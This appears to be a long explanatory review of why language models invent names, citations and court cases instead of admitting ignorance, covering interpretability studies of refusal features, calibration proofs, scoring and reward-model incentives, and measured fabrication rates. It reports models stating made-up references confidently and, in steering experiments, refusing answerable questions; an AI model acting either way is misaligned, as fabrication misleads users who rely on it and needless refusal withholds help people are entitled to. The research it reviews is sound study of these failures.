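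Models have a rough equivalent of the feeling of knowing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This comparison predicted correct answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.82 for the largest, where 0.5 is chance. After training on new facts, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 12 percentage points more questions correctly, but its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

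Even an accurate score of this kind predicts only whether the answer will be right. A low score could mean that the model hasn't stored the name or that it has stored the name but fails to retrieve it, so the model can't use the score to judge whether thinking would help.

A model can also reply "unsure" when it has the right answer stored. When Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, blocked that reply in LLaMA3-70B, its share of right answers about well-known entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. But blocking the reply also forces a model to guess when it has nothing stored.

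Since a model can't reliably tell the two cases apart in advance, it can think first and check whether repeated attempts produce the same name. Agreement is evidence but not proof, since Gemma would have said "BMW" most of the time. But if a model keeps producing the Privacy Act 2020 with a different section number each time, it has good reason to name the act and leave out the section.

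## What happens inside a model when it names something instead of admitting ignorance?

A model that hasn't stored a name, or can't recall it, still has to write something. It can start an apology or a name, and researchers have begun to trace what determines which it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked it for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model apologized and declined to name one.

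### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced these replies by building a stand-in for the model in which 30 million "features" replace part of the original network. A feature is a unit of activity that often matches something a person can recognize, such as first names or sports. For each prompt, they mapped which features raised or suppressed others as the stand-in produced the first word of the reply. The map describes only the stand-in, so they altered the same features in Claude itself and observed the effect on its replies.

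Their simplest case is an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model was merely continuing a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The map for the chat reply shows three influences:

1. Features that respond to chats in general activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push towards an apology. This seems to happen by default, whatever the user asks.
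2. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which push the same way.
3. Features for sports push towards naming a sport, but too weakly to win.

The same question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the tendency to name a sport prevails. On this account, the model declines to answer unless the question activates features for something familiar.

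The Karpathy question activated several of the same "known" features, though more weakly than the Jordan question did. The Batson question activated none of the "known answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
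| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" | The model still does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Raise "known answer" | The model fabricates an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | The model eventually declines |

The Karpathy reply went wrong because the model's familiarity with Karpathy suppressed the apology, even though the question was about a paper and the model had no title to offer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, calls this a misfire. Without the apology, the model had to produce some title, and a famous deep-learning paper is a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher.

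The missing paper is a known-unknown entity, and the model could truthfully have replied that Karpathy has published on deep learning but that it couldn't give a title. Many questions describe a missing thing in terms of familiar ones. The question about New Zealand's breach statute mentions a well-known country and a common kind of law, so the same mechanism might suppress an admission of ignorance there too, although the study included no such questions.

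The evidence for this circuit has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Raising the "unknown name" features should have made the model less likely to answer about Jordan, but it didn't. They also had to activate the features much more strongly than the original prompts did to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

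### Steering between refusal and invention

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar features in open models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these patterns, which researchers also call features, match a recognizable concept.

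Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between and looked for features that were active on one group of names but rarely on the other. The best two features worked across all four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one was active for *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and the other for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

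To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state while it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the list of numbers that makes up the state, d is the feature's pattern (its "direction") and α is the strength of the push. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat model refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from writing this direction into its state made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

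The unknown-entity direction also made later parts of the network attend less to the name. Some of those parts normally extract facts about the named thing, so a signal of unfamiliarity may hinder recall as well as prompt a refusal.

Another feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, predicted whether an answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as "His condition was not disclosed" and on reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Writers use such phrases when a fact exists but they don't know it. This feature is the closest thing in these studies to a signal for a known-unknown entity, but Ferrando and colleagues used it to predict errors, not to change what the model wrote.

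### Does the model itself rely on these features?

Strong enough steering can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) checked the two Gemma features for this problem. When they repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, the share of abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. But the steering also drove the unknown-entity feature to a value of about 118, while its highest natural value on a similar set of questions was 31.7.

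They therefore set the feature to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, on the last token of each name. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting the feature to 118 on the same token raised abstentions by 12 points.

A second test used pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Che and Li copied a feature's value from the unknown question into the known one and measured how much of this gap appeared. They also copied the value from the known question into the unknown one and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They repeated the test with a broader signal, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names.

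| Signal | Share of the gap that copying creates | Share of the gap that copying removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four figures for the single features is clearly different from zero. The test can detect strong effects. When Che and Li applied it to a set of features that help another model choose between "is" and "are", copying created or removed about 95% of the difference.

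The average difference does better, but inconsistently. In Llama, copying the signal is almost enough to produce abstention, yet removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it has a larger effect than adding it. The models may carry information about familiarity in several places at once, which would explain these results. Che and Li also note that later parts of a network can compensate for an edit, so the small removal effects may understate how much a signal contributes.

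An experiment with nicknames supports the idea that the useful information lies outside any one feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state at the name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

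*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a similar gap between detecting a fake name and acting on it. From layer 5 onwards, a simple test of the model's internal state perfectly separated fake entities from real ones. Pushing that state along the direction that separated them barely changed the model's refusals and made fabrication worse, because a mechanism that copies the name into the output overwhelmed the signal. The gap appeared in four models and existed before they learned to follow instructions.

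These results weaken the evidence from steering, which Lindsey and colleagues also relied on at unusually high strengths. But the results do not refute the account of Claude, which involves many features working together in a different model.

### Familiarity that never reaches the reply

A model can also have a good internal signal of how familiar something is and still never refuse to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up to the study of Bielik models, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented ones. The real ones ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. A probe read each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

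In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. In Bielik and PLLuM, the two families trained heavily on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with a name's popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11. A model's familiarity with a name can therefore vary by degree, at least when its training data covers the subject well enough.

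Of those four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused, while the other three gave 1,600 answers each. Gemma's refusals did not depend on familiarity alone, since it refused 52–64% of the time for real people, varying by profession, and 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka describes this as a policy of caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal.

Steering Gemma-4-12B one way along a familiarity direction raised its refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it the other way cut its refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and it wrote fluent made-up biographies instead. Brzezinka tested the direction on the same 126 athletes used to find it and applied it to every token, so the experiment does not show that the model's refusals normally depend on it. Brzezinka also warns that a model can register that something exists while having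 no usable facts about it, which is close to what happened with Karpathy.

### Committing early and correcting late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models give answers even when they already contain information about what they can't answer. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing.

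They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token. At that point the network has given every possible token a score, called a logit. They sorted the tokens into a set A, which can start a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and a set C, which contains everything else. The commit-abstain margin is the difference between the highest scores in each set:

Δ = (highest logit in C) − (highest logit in A)

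If the margin Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

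Because each part of the network adds its output to a running total, Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into contributions from individual parts. A small share of the parts, typically about 5%, mattered most. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act earlier. Through the first 80% of the layers, the total moved towards answering whether or not the model went on to abstain. When the model rightly abstained, the total then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the late correction was too small to reverse it.

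Amplifying the parts that favour abstention, by up to three times, cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable questions. Even amplifying them 1,000 times left some wrongful answers, whereas strengthening the parts that favour answering nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether the model should answer, based on the separate contributions of the important parts instead of their sum. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. A similar network that read other, randomly chosen parts was correct at most about 69% of the time, so the gain depends on reading the right ones. On two sets of questions not used in training, the original network improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points.

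Nobody could answer these questions from the information given, or at all. The New Zealand question does have an answer, the title of the breach statute, but the model lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues make no claims about wrong answers to answerable questions, so it remains open whether models commit early in the same way when an answer exists but they lack it.

### Some blanks are easier to fill

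Models also invent answers to some types of question more readily than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up subjects, using 15 types of question with 200 subjects each. One model answered "Scorpius" when asked for the constellation of the nonexistent star Bolo-03459, and one answered "United States" when asked for the country of the nonexistent Tedoso Hall.

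Their explanation starts from the way models represent relations such as "is in the country of". For some relations, a single formula roughly converts the internal representation of any subject, s, into that of the right answer, o:

o ≈ Ws + b

The numbers in W and b stay the same for every subject. For each relation, Lu and colleagues fitted such a formula to real examples and scored how much closer its output came to the right answers than the subjects' own representations did. Constellations scored 0.92 and countries 0.94, but company chief executives only 0.62. The models tended to invent answers instead of declining more often for relations with higher scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

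A formula that works for every subject will also produce something for a subject that does not exist. That may be why these blanks are easy to fill, but the evidence is only correlational. Countries and constellations are also easy to guess because each comes from a short list with some very common entries. Lu and colleagues found that their score still helped after they allowed for such differences, but could not fully separate the two explanations.

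The score also predicted what kind of mistake a model makes about real subjects. For relations with high scores, wrong answers were more often real things of the right kind, such as Nike as the developer of a camera fitting. Models more often made up a name when the score was low, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. A real company given as a wrong answer is harder to notice than an invented name, which a search would quickly cast doubt on.

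### Two outcomes where a reply could take many forms

These studies all contrast answering with refusing, and none isolates the choice of a coarser answer. One of the newest, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), compares three reasons for abstaining: the model may lack the knowledge, the question may be ambiguous, or an answer may be harmful. For missing knowledge, the researchers paired questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*, and took the average difference in the model's internal state between the two.

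Adding or subtracting this difference in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it abstain more or less often. But the direction for each reason also affected abstention for the other two, so all three directions appear to reflect a general tendency to withhold an answer. Adding them made the model decline more questions it should have answered. This method is too imprecise to make a model give a law's country and subject while leaving out its title.

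Suppose a model writes, "A New Zealand statute requires this, but I can't give its title." Published scoring methods would classify this reply differently. Che and Li count a hedged reply as an answer if it has enough substance, and as an abstention if it doesn't. Lu and colleagues allow only a refusal or a specific value, so they would probably count it as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues measure whether the model leans toward answering or abstaining before the first token. They would probably count this reply as a commitment to answer, because "A" does not start any of their usual phrases for abstaining. Their measurement would be identical if the model went on to write "A New Zealand statute, the Data Security Act 2016, requires this."

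## Why do training and scoring favour an invented name?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers adjust the base model using example conversations, people's ratings and automatic marking. Invented details could come from pretraining and persist because post-training and tests reward guessing. They could also persist because models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

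### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a good base model will produce some falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. Suppose the text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The argument then has four steps:

1. If 20% of the statements are one-offs, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text of the same kind will be new to the model. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
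2. A base model that predicts text well will therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen.
3. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.
4. When the model generates birthday statements, about 20% of them will be false.

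The second step assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. This kind of calibration concerns how common a statement is, not how often an answer is right. Pretraining pushes models towards it, because a model that systematically gave some statements too much probability could predict text better by giving them less.

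*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. In the recognition task, the model sorts an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones by whether it gives each a probability above a fixed cut-off. A calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting task. For birthdays it has never seen, the model sorts little better than chance.

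For facts without a pattern, they derive this floor, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training examples that are one-offs, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With s = 20%, m = 364, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the floor is 18.9%. With a million examples, the floor is only 7.7%, because the third term is much larger. They also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about s, so no proof could raise the floor much higher.

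### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, and that there is only one way to write each answer. Relaxing these assumptions would probably add errors. The proof also assumes that facts follow no pattern, and relaxing that assumption would probably reduce errors. If most novels set in the Hebrides had Scottish authors, a model could use that pattern to narrow down who wrote one, even if it had never seen the author named.

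The original theorem also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions gives no useful floor once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen candidates.

The floor doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal web pages, in catalogues and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala say their result gives no statistical reason for models to invent titles, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many. Failures of storage and recall are the more likely cause for titles, and probably also for statutes such as the Privacy Act 2020, which many law firms have written about. The theorem fits a one-off date in an obituary much better.

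### Why a model that abstains can escape

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. Suppose 5% of the questions in the training text have the answer "I don't know". The model gives that answer 100% of the time, so its miscalibration, δ, is 0.95. At most 95% of the training examples can be one-offs, so the theorem's floor on the error rate falls below zero.

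Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough, because a calibrated model would repeat them only about as often as the text does. The model has to decline whenever it lacks the answer, even if that means departing from the text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that does this. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". So the theorem shows that errors are unavoidable for calibrated base models, not for every possible system. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

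### How marking rewards a guess

Post-training could therefore teach models to decline, but most tests don't reward it. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a certain thriller and is 30% confident that it was Alistair MacLean and 95% confident that it was a Scottish novelist. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, naming MacLean earns 0.30 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher average score than declining.

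In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should decline. At exactly 75% confidence, a guess would be worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining.

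| Reply | Right-or-wrong marking | Penalty of 3 for errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Alistair MacLean" | 0.30 | −1.8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "A Scottish novelist" | 0 | 0 if the marker treats it as declining, −3 if as a wrong answer |

Ordinary marking gives no credit for a true but less specific answer, such as "a Scottish novelist" in place of the author's name, and penalties alone don't change that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplify by sorting replies into right, wrong and declined. Other scoring methods give partial credit for less specific answers.

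"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a mid-2025 review of ten tests from popular leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies out of 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so admitting ignorance could still score lower than inventing something.

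Two OpenAI models show how much this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini looks better if only right answers count:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

When told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini because it declined to answer, not because it knew less. OpenAI released it despite the lower score, so accuracy on such tests doesn't entirely determine what developers build.

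Kalai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary marking discourages a simple safeguard. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
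| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard improves every model's score. Explaining the scoring in the question made the models decline more often, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

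Penalties can also favour a useless model. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) applied a penalty of 1 to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o dropped from second place to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can choose the one that matches how much an error would harm them.

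### The cost in lost correct answers

Yona and colleagues argue instead that models lack a good enough signal of which answers to withhold. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each at random, with correct answers tending to score higher but a large overlap between the two groups. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated and raised the cut-off below which the model declines to answer. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% in this way discarded 52% of the correct answers.

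The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. Of the 41 answers it still gives, 12% are wrong.

The simulation's AUROC of 0.71 is near the bottom of the published range of 0.70 to 0.85. One study that Yona and colleagues cite reported an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and a third measured 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the same cut in errors would lose about 28% of the correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95, and Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on such questions.

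Yona and colleagues argue that most developers are unwilling to sell a model that refuses many questions it could have answered correctly. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while the more cautious ones also give fewer correct answers. None of the models combines high accuracy with few errors.

Results from the two-answer safeguard suggest that the simulation may overstate how many right answers are lost when errors are cut moderately. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made about two-thirds fewer errors and lost about 14% of their right answers. The simulated model would lose more than a third of its right answers for the same cut in errors. However, Grok 4 lost 27% of its right answers, and no model got its errors down to 5%.

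### Incentives or information?

In both explanations, a model that always answers will make errors it could avoid by declining. The explanations differ on why models don't decline. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination mainly as a problem of incentives, which better marking could fix. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can learn to separate what they know from what they don't, whatever the incentives. They present this as a conjecture, and the hidden knowledge that probes have found inside models is some evidence against it.

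Applying penalties to the simulated model shows how the two fit together:

| Policy, per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything (75 right, 25 wrong) | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Decline often (36 right, 5 wrong) | 36 | 31 | 21 |

A model that often declines scores better only if the penalty for an error is almost twice the credit for a right answer. A high enough penalty gives a developer a reason to accept the loss of 39 right answers, but only a better confidence signal can reduce that loss. Yona and colleagues would rather keep the doubtful answers and have the model express its doubt.

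### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers often train models on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, the language model will learn to avoid them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a slight dislike of expressed doubt in several public sets of ratings. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies. Raters preferred plain statements. A reward model trained on these ratings scored plain openings to an answer 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

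People also tend to rely on plain statements. In a separate experiment, 25 participants saw only the beginning of an AI's reply to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. An invented name in a plain sentence therefore fits what raters prefer and what readers tend to rely on.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested that reward model and four more recent ones, including the leader on a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this warning than without it, but all five did the opposite. When only the right answer carried the warning, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

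Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by removing one direction, associated with hedging, from the reward models' internal states. This suggests that developers could correct the bias without collecting new ratings. Training without a reward model may not avoid the bias, though. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a similar one in a language model trained directly on preferences.

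All these experiments varied how confident a reply sounded, not how specific it was, so they don't show whether a rater would prefer "Alistair MacLean" to "a Scottish novelist" if both were stated plainly.

### Reasoning training and the habit of answering

Developers also train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems they work through. If every other response gets zero reward, this training encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong marking does. A model gets nothing for declining a hard problem, but a guess is occasionally right, and the reward then makes the model more likely to guess again.

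AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. According to Ravikumar, training for reasoning weakened abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and the test suite focuses on questions that have no answer rather than on names a model has forgotten.

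In a separate 2026 study that Ravikumar also describes, Yin and colleagues gave models tasks with no suitable tool available. Reasoning training made the models more likely to call a tool that didn't exist, even when the training consisted only of school mathematics problems. The tendency to always produce something had therefore spread to a very different task. Further training on preferences reduced the invented calls but made the models less useful.

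This side effect is avoidable. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Reasoning also helps models recall stored names, so a reasoning model may give more right answers and still be worse at declining questions it can't answer.

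## How often do models invent references, court cases and other entities?

When a user asks for papers on a topic, a model may have good evidence that such papers exist but lack their titles. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

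Both models are now obsolete, and no single figure has replaced their rates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 with rates from 19.9% to 91.4%. The rate depends on the topic as well as the model. Linardon and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

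### Ten models and 69,557 references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger test on ten models without search. It covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. For each topic, Naser asked for the most influential papers and, separately, for the most significant advances since 2020. The instructions said "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and also "List at least 8 papers", which conflict if a model is confident of fewer than eight.

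Naser looked up every reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted references that scored at least 80 as real and called the rest hallucinated. However, 58.3% of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these, and 71 were real papers. The looser cut-off of 65 therefore probably gives a more accurate hallucination rate.

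| Model | References given | Not matched at 80 | Not matched at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

Across all ten models, the looser cut-off lowered the share of unmatched references from 42% to 17%. Newer models were not always better, since Anthropic's small model got worse between versions while OpenAI's improved.

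These figures may still understate how often the models invent references from memory. Some prompts asked the model to choose five papers from a supplied list, and the totals appear to include those choices. That would explain why, at the stricter cut-off, Naser reports rates of 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones, both above the overall 42%. It would also make GPT-5-mini look better by comparison, because it gave less than half as many references as most of the other models, so a larger share of them may have come from the lists.

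All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers. They also did worse in structural engineering (50.1% at the stricter cut-off) than in AI (26.6%). Both results fit the evidence that models better store and recall names that appear often in the training text. Influential papers appear in many reference lists, and AI researchers post much of their work online.

Naser concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, because none of 3,030 replies to a control prompt contained a formal citation. But the control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

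Invented references also tended to change from one attempt to the next. Of the references a model gave in only one of three attempts, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Part of that difference may come from papers on the supplied lists, which a model could easily choose again.

### Kinds of invented reference

A model can get some parts of a reference right and make up others. These examples are based on a real work, Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), and their wrong details are made up.

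| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | Grice's "Seven Maxims of Silence" (1981) | No catalogue lists the title |
| Distorted title | Grice's "The Logic of Conversational Norms" (1975) | A search finds a similar title by the same author |
| Real work, wrong authors | "Logic and Conversation", by Quine | The title exists under another name |
| Real work, wrong identifier | The right author and title with another article's DOI, the permanent code publishers give an article | The link opens the wrong article |
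| Real work, wrong claim | Grice cited for measuring how fast listeners respond | Only reading the work would reveal it |

Distorted titles seem to be more common than wholly invented ones. Of the references below Naser's looser cut-off, about three-quarters scored 50 to 64, a range Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. About one in seven scored below 30, meaning they resembled nothing in the databases. OpenAI's two small GPT-5 models were unusual because many of their titles were only loosely related to any real paper.

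Walters and Wilder often found real authors' names attached to invented titles. Such a reference can fool an expert who recognizes the name and knows that the person works on the subject. As with the question about Karpathy's papers, a truthful reply could give the author and the subject and leave the title blank.

### Tests with court cases

Lawyers cite cases by name, volume and page, so a model can get several details of a citation wrong. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked models specific questions, such as who wrote the opinion, about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models also often accepted false premises, for example that a judge had dissented from a decision.

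Most of the questions named a real case and asked for a fact about it, so a wrong answer usually meant a wrong judge, court or outcome. These rates therefore don't measure how often models invent cases.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024) later tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of real cases before answering. The tools still hallucinated in 17–33% of replies. These figures include replies that cite real cases for claims the cases do not support. This is the last kind of error in the table above, and a database lookup does not prevent it.

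### Names that belong to nothing

Other tests give the model the name of something that doesn't exist and check whether it notices. Bang and colleagues included such a test in HalluLens and made up the names in two ways. They swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. They also had language models invent shops, events and products, and ran web searches to make sure none existed. They then asked 13 models, most of them from 2024, to describe the invented things.

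| Model | Accepted recombined species and medicines | Accepted invented shops, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 78% |

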